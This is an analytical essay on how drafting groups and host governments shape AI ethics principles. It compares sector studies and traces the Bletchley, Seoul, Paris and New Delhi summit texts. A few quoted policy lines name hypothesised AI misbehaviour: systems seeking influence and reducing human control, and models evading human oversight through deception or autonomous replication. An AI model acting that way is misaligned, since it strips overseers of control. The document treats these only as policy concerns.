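A shared heading is weak evidence of a shared view. Corrêa and colleagues cite one document that defines fairness as AI providing opportunities for everyone and another that defines it as AI not causing unjust harm. Most documents hold developers accountable for their systems, but some extend the responsibility to users and even to the algorithms. Documents also borrow from each other, as the G20 did from the OECD, so ten texts with the same list of principles may represent far fewer than ten separate judgements.

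Jobin and colleagues noticed that the sectors differed more over remedies than over principles. To achieve transparency, data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Companies wrote much more about "bias" than about "discrimination", a word with legal consequences. Public bodies stressed the effects on jobs, while companies tended to stress the benefits for customers. Such differences don't show up in a list of principles, though Jobin and colleagues describe them as tendencies and don't give counts for each sector.

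At least one difference favors companies. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024), in another version of *Worldwide AI Ethics*, cite a comparison by the legal scholar Jessica Fjeld and her colleagues of 36 prominent documents. Human rights appeared in 88% of the company documents and 80% of those from civil society, but in only 46% of those from governments. The samples are small (about 7 of 8 company documents and 6 of 13 government ones), and a company loses little by mentioning human rights. Still, the result counts against expecting governments to be the natural defenders of rights in a drafting group.

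### Counting topics by sector

Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) made the most careful comparison by sector in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, looking for differences as well as agreement. They started with 224 documents and kept 112, which came from 25 countries, were available in English and were published between January 2016 and July 2019. Public bodies wrote 54, companies 26 and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) 32. The NGO category included universities and professional associations as well as campaign groups.

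Earlier researchers had usually recorded whether a document contained each of five to ten broad principles. Schiff and colleagues used 25 narrower topics and scored each from 0 to 2. A topic scored 0 if absent and 1 if mentioned only in passing. It scored 2 if it had its own section or principle, or if the text did at least two of three things: define it, explain why it mattered, or recommend what to do. The lead author and one other person coded each document separately. The pairs then spent more than 40 hours settling their disagreements.

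"Breadth" is the number of topics, out of 25, that a document mentions at all. "Depth" is the average score across all 25.

| | Public bodies | NGOs | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 32 | 26 |
| Breadth (topics out of 25) | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Depth (0 to 2) | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Share discussing a law in detail | More than half | About a third | About a fifth |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |

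The sectors agreed on the five most prominent topics: social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability. Their priorities otherwise differed. Companies gave relatively high priority to problems that engineers can claim to fix, such as bias. NGOs wrote more than companies about accountability, misuse and misinformation. Public bodies gave the most attention to economic growth and unemployment, but not as much to inequality or human rights. Schiff and colleagues concluded that economic aims drove many government documents, often more openly than company ones. A host that replaced some executives with officials might therefore get a text with more about jobs and at least as much about competitiveness.

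Artificial general intelligence and existential threats were among the least covered topics in the collection. Most of the documents that did discuss them called them uncertain or unrealistic, as the HLEG's footnote did. Other comparisons also found little coverage. Corrêa and colleagues classed only about 2% of their documents as mainly concerned with long-term problems. Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, in *Mapping AI Ethics* (2024), searched 436 documents by computer and found the term "artificial general intelligence" or its abbreviation in about 7%. The neglect was too widespread to blame on company authors. It fits the view that few authors of any kind raise these risks unprompted, but no comparison recorded which groups had included safety researchers, so we can't tell whether including them made a difference.

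Schiff and colleagues also rated how open the drafting had been. A document scored 1 if a single organisation or small committee wrote it, 2 if several organisations or a moderate number of people did, and 3 if many people or organisations wrote or advised on it, for example through workshops or a public comment period. About half of the public-sector documents scored 3 and another quarter scored 2, while about three quarters of the company documents scored 1. Across the collection, documents drafted less openly tended to have narrower coverage.

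*Artificial intelligence ethics has a black box problem* (2023) found a similar pattern. Of the 47 major documents it examined, only 38% reported any engagement with stakeholders. Those that did gave more comprehensive guidance, and companies were the least likely to engage. The two studies probably share many documents, though, so the second is only partly independent evidence.

### Other explanations for the gap

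Document length is the most obvious alternative explanation. Company documents averaged 14 pages, about a third as long as the others, so they had less room to cover all 25 topics. Length can't explain everything, because public documents covered slightly more topics than NGO documents in fewer pages, but Schiff and colleagues accept that it could account for some of their findings.

The difference in depth mostly reflects the difference in breadth. Every missing topic counts as a zero in the average, so a document that covers fewer topics gets a lower depth score. When Schiff and colleagues left out the missing topics, all three sectors averaged between 1.5 and 1.63. Companies covered fewer topics, but about as fully as the other two sectors did.

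A document's content also depends on its purpose. Jobin and colleagues found that 24 of their 84 documents were addressed to the issuer's own staff, members or similar groups. A ministry can hardly leave unemployment out of a national strategy, but a bank has little reason to cover it in rules for its own data scientists. The same bank's delegate might readily discuss unemployment in a government's expert group.

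Schiff and colleagues based their participation scores on each document's account of its own drafting and did not ask the organisations for more information. Government departments routinely describe their consultations, but a company that had consulted widely without mentioning it would have been scored as closed. Corrêa and colleagues found that 66% of the documents they reviewed named no authors, so outsiders often can't check who took part.

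Even an accurate score would show little about who took part. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares responses to AI consultations in three countries. In Australia, 36% came from individuals and 24% from companies. In one of the other countries, academics sent 42 of roughly 73 responses and civil society organisations sent three. Either consultation could get the top score on Schiff and colleagues' scale.

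Schiff and colleagues call the correlations inconclusive. Their regressions tested one factor at a time, but the factors overlapped, since public documents were longer, drafted more openly and written for a wider purpose. With 112 documents, separating the effect of openness from the effects of length and purpose would be difficult even with better statistical methods.

### From the author's sector to the seats in a group

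Even if the gap between sectors is real, it doesn't show whether the choice of who is invited to a convening affects the resulting document. Schiff and colleagues assigned each document to one sector, using the first organisation named when several had written it together. By that rule the HLEG's guidelines and the OECD's principles are both public documents, yet industry had a far larger share of the seats in the HLEG than in AIGO. The argument over industry seats is about differences among public documents, which an average of 54 documents can't reveal.

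The openness score doesn't help either, because it measures how many people took part, and the dispute is about which people did. A text by 50 executives from 50 companies could score 3, while a text by four consumer advocates from one organisation would score 1.

A group with half its seats from industry would not necessarily write principles halfway between those of companies and those of other organizations, because a company that writes its own principles has nobody to persuade. In a group that works by consensus, each member can usually get a topic added, since the others lose little by agreeing, but each member can also block a ban. Adding a sector to such a group would therefore tend to make the text broader but weaker, and counting topics would miss the weakening.

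When the HLEG turned its red lines into "critical concerns", the EU's guidelines still discussed scoring citizens and identifying faces, so a count of topics would hardly have changed. Most comparisons would also have missed the revision because they leave out earlier versions. Schiff and colleagues kept only the latest version of each document, and Gornet and colleagues excluded drafts. Both choices make sense for a survey of finished texts, but they discard the best evidence of what happened during the writing.

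*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) comes closer by examining how often a single organisation, OpenAI, uses the language of ethics in its publications. Two of the three texts with the highest density of this language had outside co-authors. They were a 2020 paper on trustworthy AI development, with 12 mentions, and the 2018 report on the malicious use of AI that Avin and Belfield drew on in their advice to the HLEG, with 9. This suggests that outside partners encourage a company to write about ethics explicitly.

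Comparing texts from one company removes some of the differences between organisations, but two texts are a very small sample. The kind of publication could also explain the result, since academic papers are expected to mention ethics and OpenAI preferred the word "safety" in texts for a wider audience. OpenAI was also only one of several institutions behind the 2018 report, so outsiders wrote it as much as OpenAI did.

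### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons cover more recent documents but still don't sort them by the mix of people who wrote them. The most relevant, *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026), collects 13 documents that the EU, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe issued between 2018 and 2025. A legal researcher coded six of them by hand, including the HLEG's guidelines, the OECD's principles and UNESCO's recommendation, and found 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six.

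That is less than a quarter, and part of the overlap exists because some of the six documents drew on others. Golpayegani and colleagues grouped the documents by the body that issued them. One could compare their codes with the membership lists of the HLEG and AIGO, but two or three groups with different tasks, hosts and rules would not show which difference mattered.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) classifies 684 American federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 by the risks and parts of the economy they address. Socioeconomic, environmental and emerging risks got comparatively little attention. For nearly every risk, fewer than half the documents that mentioned it gave enough detail to meet the study's threshold for good coverage. Because all the documents come from government, the study can't compare them with documents from other sources,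 but it shows that government documents can also lack detail. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) covers 44 government and company documents, but it mainly compares the two countries.

| Comparison | Documents | How the researchers sorted them |
|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Type and country of issuer |
| Schiff and colleagues | 112 | Sector of the first-named organisation |
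| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Type of institution, country, year |
| Gornet and colleagues | 436 | Vocabulary and themes |
| Golpayegani and colleagues | 13 | Issuing body |
| *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* | 44 | Country |
| *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* | 684 | Risk and part of the economy |

Public comments on proposed rules make it easier to compare sectors, because the author's sector is usually clear. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), civil society organisations cited every type of evidence at two to three times the rate of business commenters. So the sectors write differently when each writes alone. That strengthens the case for hearing from civil society, but it doesn't show how much of the evidence regulators used.

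Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, come closest to linking membership with what documents say. They interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council and analysed 49 governance documents from 19 American states. One of their proposed measures, the "standing gap", compares the groups of people named in a document with those on the membership roster, the witness list and the drafting body. For example, there is a gap if a plan names benefit claimants as people at risk but no claimant or claimants' organisation took part.

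Gaikwad and colleagues' way of reading documents would also improve on counting topics, because they ask whether someone affected by an AI system can find out about it, challenge a decision and get it corrected. North Carolina's rules tell state agencies to notify people who may be affected by AI, but also state that they create no enforceable right. A count of topics would show that the document covers notice, while Gaikwad and colleagues record a duty that nobody outside the government can enforce.

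The standing gap shows who was absent, but not what their absence changed. The council members gave other reasons for the missing protections, such as the council's purely advisory role and the lack of staff to handle complaints. Including a claimant might have made the gap more visible without giving the council the power to close it.

### The study that would settle the question

A decisive study would compare groups with the same task, rules and time, but different shares of industry seats. A rough calculation shows why existing groups can't provide this comparison. In the data from Schiff and colleagues, company documents covered 3.2 fewer topics than the overall average, a gap of about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the documents vary). If coverage fell in a straight line from 16.6 topics in a group with no industry seats to 12 in a group with only industry seats, a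 group with 50% industry seats would cover about 1.8 fewer topics than a group with 10%, or roughly half a standard deviation.

By a common statistical rule of thumb, researchers would need about 16 × (3.2 ÷ 1.8)², or roughly 50 groups of each kind, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Governments have not convened 100 comparable groups. The straight line is only an assumption, and a larger effect would take fewer groups to detect. But researchers comparing five or ten groups could easily miss a real effect or mistake chance for one.

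Researchers could instead compare documents in an experiment. They could recruit people who work for companies, unions, universities, consumer groups and safety organisations, and assign them at random to committees of ten, some with one company member and others with five. Random assignment matters because a real host picks members with an outcome in mind, so a group with few companies might write a strict text only because the host wanted strict rules.

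For a document to reflect who wrote it, the drafting task would have to force people to disagree. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) found this in simulations where AI agents represented invented people and drafted rules for AI swarms, which are large groups of AI systems that work together. In 1,000 of these deliberations, the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity because general statements satisfied everyone. The quick agreement may be partly a habit of AI agents, but such general wording would also explain why so many real principles documents agree.

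Anthis and colleagues then gave the agents a fixed budget to divide among four priorities. For AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. More money for one meant less for another. They measured each participant's influence by how close the final budget came to the one that participant had wanted:

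similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the four differences, in percentage points)

If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chose 25 for each, the differences would be 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, and half of that is 20, so the similarity is 80.

Researchers randomly varied how each agent behaved across 5,947 simulated deliberations. Agents had more influence when they spoke later or were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Whether they argued with logic or personal stories made no significant difference. Their influence also depended on the AI model used. The researchers also tested the budget task with 746 people who worked with AI agents.

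These experiments didn't vary the sectors in a group, and simulated people may behave unlike lobbyists or union officials. But they show that researchers can measure each participant's influence on a final text, which they can't learn from a list of members. They also suggest that members with equal seats may have very unequal influence. In a real group, a delegate whose employer has staff to draft amendments, as some of CAHAI's observers did, might have an advantage similar to that of a simulated participant who writes longer messages.

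In a study of principles documents, each committee would also write a list of banned uses, since a budget can't show what a committee would prohibit outright. Coders who didn't know the committee's membership would score how strict the bans were, who could enforce them and what exceptions they allowed. The committees would keep every draft. Half the committees could work by consensus and half by majority vote, to test whether industry members have more effect when they can hold up a decision.

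Governments could make real groups easier to study by publishing better records. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is a partial example. Its working group published a draft online in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them. The final version summarises the feedback and explains how the group used it, but doesn't attribute comments to individuals, in line with the privacy terms on the feedback form. If the group had labelled each suggestion with the sector it came from, readers could have traced which sectors changed the text without respondents losing their anonymity.

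## Does the guest list or the host decide the text?

Labelling every suggestion with its author's sector would still miss the decisions a government makes before drafting starts. The host chooses a subject, and can then invite people who suit it and leave the wording to officials, who negotiate it with other governments. If convenings work like this, the text will match the members' expertise even though the members changed nothing. For example, a summit on catastrophic risk will invite safety researchers and produce a declaration that covers catastrophic risk, but the declaration might have been the same without them.

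The AI summits are useful for studying this question because a different government has led each one since 2023 and each produced a text. For Bletchley, the public record is also detailed enough to establish the order in which the host made its decisions.

### The order of events at Bletchley

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
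| June | Britain announced the summit |
| Around the end of August | The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, held a round table with civil society groups |
| 4 September | Britain published five objectives and opened formal talks with countries and some AI companies |
| 25 September | Britain published the summit's scope, with officials already seeking support for a joint statement |
| 4 October | The organisers were still deciding on invitations |
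| 16 October | Britain published the programme; the leaked draft declaration has the same date |
| 25 October | Officials' deadline for the final wording |
| 31 October | Britain published the guest list |
| 1 November | Britain published the declaration |

The UK government set the subject first. The objectives it published on 4 September were already about risks from "frontier AI", its term for the most capable general-purpose models. The government then narrowed the scope to two risks, misuse (such as help with biological or cyber attacks) and loss of control. It acknowledged misinformation, bias and mass automation but thought them "best addressed by the existing international processes".

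The choice of companies followed from that scope. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reports that many start-ups and investors wanted to come. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, wrote that only companies "building the most powerful models" would be invited. Ministers also screened the list for national security, according to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*.

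The steps overlapped, though, and publication dates don't show when decisions were made. Stacey and Milmo (2023) reported in *No 10 To Warn About Risks Of Using AI In Bioweapon Creation* that by 25 September officials were touring the world to gather support for a joint statement. The officials must have known by then which governments they wanted. In October Sunak's advisers travelled to China, the EU and the United States to settle the text, according to Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*.

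Other guests had much less chance to affect the wording. Before the summit, the government held four official workshops, with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade association techUK and the Royal Society, and promised that the results would feed into its planning. Two of them took place after the date on the draft, and the Royal Society's fell on the day the wording was due. The public didn't know who was coming. Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit* (2023) describes a non-profit's failed attempts to get the guest list from the department, which replied that it did not confirm attendees so far in advance. By the time anyone could object to the list, the negotiators should have finished.

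### What the negotiators changed

Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted leaked parts of the draft in a Bloomberg story, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. Readers can compare them with the final text in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

| Draft, 16 October | Final text, 1 November |
|---|---|
| AI "must be" human-centric, safe, trustworthy and responsible | AI "should be" all of these |
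| Systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| "potentially dangerous" capabilities | "potentially harmful" systems |

The final text kept the subject and the word "catastrophic". Most of the other edits made the text milder, and they also removed the image of machines seeking influence. A safety researcher is unlikely to have asked for that. Diplomats had an obvious motive to soften the text because they needed 28 governments to agree, and Clifford later told MPs that they had to keep the declaration "relatively high-level". Companies might have wanted the change too. Bloomberg reported that the draft had gone to attendees but did not specify whether these included anyone from outside government.

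The final text is also broader than the published scope. It has a sentence on human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, and it names disinformation as a risk that frontier systems may amplify. Some of this may already have been in the draft, since only fragments leaked. But the broader scope fits what Clifford told MPs a week after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He was asked which points had been hardest to agree, and he listed open-source models, the place of poorer countries in a market that a few companies dominate, and whether bias and unequal economic effects count as safety issues.

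So the host set the subject at Bletchley, and the negotiations probably softened and widened it. This raises the question of who influenced the host. Sunak met the three company heads before he announced the summit. In July, four AI companies launched the Frontier Model Forum and defined "frontier" models in words close to those the government used in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objecting that the term "excludes the existing models from governance, regulation, and attention". The government said it had built on definitions from both civil society and companies.

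None of this proves that companies chose the subject. Sunak may have called them in because he was already worried, and scientists were publicly warning about severe risks that spring. But a company that helps a prime minister decide what a summit is about has more influence than any seat at the summit could give it, and a guest count doesn't measure that influence.

### One summit, two guest lists

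At Bletchley, too, two groups met under the same host and produced very different texts. On the first day, ministers from 28 countries, including China, backed a general declaration. On the second day, Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea, Australia and nine AI companies. The companies agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release.

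This may be weaker evidence that attendees shape the text than it looks, because Clifford told the MPs that the organisers had always planned a session for "like-minded" countries. He said they left China out because its AI companies did not serve Western customers and the British government judged that it could not discuss intrusive security testing with Beijing. On this account, the organisers wanted a testing agreement and invited the people who could make one. Clifford had an interest in making China's absence look planned, but his explanation is plausible.

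The company list had a similar origin, with most of the names coming from an earlier text. Seven of the nine companies had already made voluntary safety commitments at the White House that summer. The organisers added the French company Mistral, as a voice for open-source models, and a company run by Elon Musk.

### Four hosts, four subjects

Asked whether the later summits would also be about safety, Clifford replied: "It will be for the hosts." They changed the subject each time.

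| Summit | Subject | Signatories | Main undertakings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Risks from the most capable models | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Build a shared scientific understanding of the risks; develop national policies; meet again |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers); China signed neither text | Connect national AI safety institutes; identify thresholds for severe risk |
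| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union, but not the US or the UK | Reduce inequalities; help developing countries build capacity |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI and national sovereignty | More than 90 countries, including the US and China | Cooperate voluntarily, with no system for tracking progress |

The Bletchley text already opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities", but the later texts balance opportunity and safety differently. The ministers' statement from Seoul, published with the leaders' texts in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has six numbered paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. The Paris signatories wrote of "reinforcing the diversity of the AI ecosystem". By New Delhi, the emphasis was on what Hickok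 and colleagues call "democratizing access to AI resources".

Seoul is the most useful of the four for separating the two explanations, because the British and South Korean hosts invited nearly the same governments as before. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the organisers kept Bletchley's invitation list. The subject still widened, as the host explanation predicts. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, announced in his opening speech that the summit would extend the discussion to innovation and inclusivity.

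The non-governmental guest list changed more, but the text changed in the opposite direction from what the numbers would suggest. The number of academic and civil society organisations fell by four fifths between the two summits, yet the ministers added a section on inclusivity. The passages on severe AI risks also became more specific, although the number of organisations working mainly on those risks fell from eight to two. The Bletchley text had one vague phrase about control, while in Seoul the ministers wrote about models that could "evade human oversight" through deception or "autonomous replication", and about models that could help with chemical and biological weapons.

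The added detail has other possible explanations. Yoshua Bengio's team had just published the interim version of its scientific report, so safety researchers may have influenced ministers through their writing. China's absence may also have made agreement easier. Britain was still a co-host and still interested in safety.

France set the agenda for the Paris summit early, and its officials told CSIS in 2024 that safety would be one of five topics. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries had agreed on a plan to develop proposals on risk thresholds, which they hoped to have in time for Paris. After the host changed, the main Paris statement contained no thresholds.

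The statement was nearly finished before the summit opened on 10 February. On 4 February, EU officials asked member states' ambassadors to endorse it, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025). Three days later they circulated a version with only "a minor update in the title", according to the cover note to the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). France's working groups could have influenced the text earlier, but speakers at the summit could not have changed much.

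But a host can't make other governments sign. The United States and Britain refused, as The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, and many others reported. Britain thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. So Britain, which had led the first summit and co-hosted the second, was unable to keep its own subject at the centre of the third, or did not try hard enough.

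A year later the United States signed in New Delhi under the same president. The declaration made no binding demands, and its subject may have made it easier to sign. Hickok and colleagues note that the White House and American AI companies increasingly use words like "sovereignty" to promote American products over Chinese ones. An Indian minister and an American official could sign the same sentence about AI sovereignty even if the minister understood it as less dependence on American companies and the official understood it as buying from them instead of from China.

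Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, also conclude that each summit's focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. Their evidence is good, since organisers of the earlier summits attended their workshop. But they also wanted the series to concentrate on the most advanced AI, and their many co-authors include safety researchers and two people from Google DeepMind.

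### A text only companies could sign

At Seoul, the two host governments also announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government published on the first day as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The 16 initial signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai. More joined before the Paris summit.

Each signatory agreed to assess the risks of its most advanced models, publish a safety framework, and set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model it could not keep below those thresholds. This is closer to a red line than anything in the final EU guidelines, even though every signatory was a company. But each company sets its own thresholds, can change them later, and faces no penalty for exceeding them.

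A union or a university could not have signed the commitments, because it has no frontier model to test or withhold. The subject therefore determined who could sign, so counting signatories by sector shows nothing about bias in the selection. It is more useful to ask who else helped to write the commitments or could check compliance. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi was a signatory, which may explain why it moved from the academic list at Bletchley to the industry list at Seoul.

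Having a Chinese signatory was an achievement, given that the Chinese government signed neither of the Seoul statements. Chinese developers may sign a text even when Beijing does not.

The commitments then shaped a later guest list, much as the White House pledges had at Bletchley. Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, explained in reply to a freedom of information request how it had chosen guests for a follow-up conference in November 2024. The main audience was staff from the signatory companies who were implementing the commitments, followed by researchers in related subjects such as risk modelling. That made sense for a conference about implementation, but it also meant that companies which had signed a text without outsiders then discussed it mostly with one another.

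### From AIGO to the OECD Council

The OECD's principles went through more stages, with governments in charge at the start and the end. A committee of national delegates set up the expert group, AIGO, which met four times up to February 2019, in Paris, at MIT and in Dubai. The committee then developed a draft Recommendation from the group's work, consulted other parts of the OECD, and approved the draft at a special session in March, two months before the Council adopted it.

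The states that supplied experts differed slightly from those that adopted the text. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had people in the AIGO expert group but were not among the first countries to adopt the Recommendation. Argentina and Brazil were, although neither had a delegate in the group. New Zealand similarly joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit, accepting wording it had not helped to write in the original group.

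The OECD published AIGO's deliberations in November 2019, so readers can compare the experts' proposals with the final text. But the delegates met in closed session, and the two documents don't show which government asked for a change, or whether the secretariat made it to match the OECD's usual legal style.

Industry had a far smaller share of the seats in the OECD's AIGO than in the EU's HLEG. If company seats were the main obstacle to red lines, the OECD's text would be more likely than the EU's to contain some, but it rules out no use of AI. The OECD's aims of trust and adoption gave it little reason to list bans, and the national governments that held most of the seats had their own reasons to avoid them. The comparison counts against the claim that fewer company seats alone would have produced prohibitions, but it offers little evidence about whether company members weakened the EU's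 text.

In May 2024 the OECD's governments revised the principles without a new expert group of the same kind. They added wording on disinformation and on people's ability to override or shut down systems that risk causing undue harm, most likely because generative AI had spread since 2022. A third explanation for differences between texts is therefore that they were written at different times, which complicates every comparison between a document from 2019 and one from 2024.

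### How to tell the two explanations apart

The host explanation fits the summits better than it fits the HLEG. The European Commission set that group's task, but the members themselves removed the red lines, and the Commission is not known to have asked them to. The difference may be that the EU's experts drafted and adopted their own text, while summit guests from outside government never did the drafting.

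The most useful evidence would be a host's first draft, published with the final version, because comparing the two would show how much the host had settled in advance. If the subject, the strength of the wording and the main commitments hardly changed, the guests had little influence. The leaked sentences from Bletchley suggest that the subject hardly changed and that the tone did, but there are too few of them to measure either.

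A record of amendments shows who asked for each change between drafts. The rapporteur's report on UNESCO's negotiations is the closest model, because it names the states behind particular proposals, including proposals that failed. Summit hosts could publish something similar a year or two after the summit, when it would cause less diplomatic embarrassment. It should include private comments from companies and campaign groups as well as governments. Otherwise, a change that a company suggested to a friendly delegation would look like the delegation's own idea.

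The third kind of evidence would come from giving the same brief to groups with different members. Bletchley's two meetings don't provide it because their briefs differed along with their guests. For the sake of continuity, Velasco and colleagues propose a permanent track on advanced AI, with a multi-year agenda set by a committee of leading AI countries, and a second track that each host controls. If governments adopted this plan, it would come closer to providing this evidence, because the subject of the first track would stay roughly constant as hosts and guests changed. But the summits take place about once a year, so a decade would yield only ten or so texts, which different political conditions would also have shaped.

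Even complete records would understate the host's influence. If the host limits the scope to misuse and loss of control, a campaign group may never propose a paragraph on welfare algorithms, so the paragraph won't appear in a list of rejected amendments. To detect this influence, researchers would have to ask participants, before the host announces the subject, what they want the text to cover.
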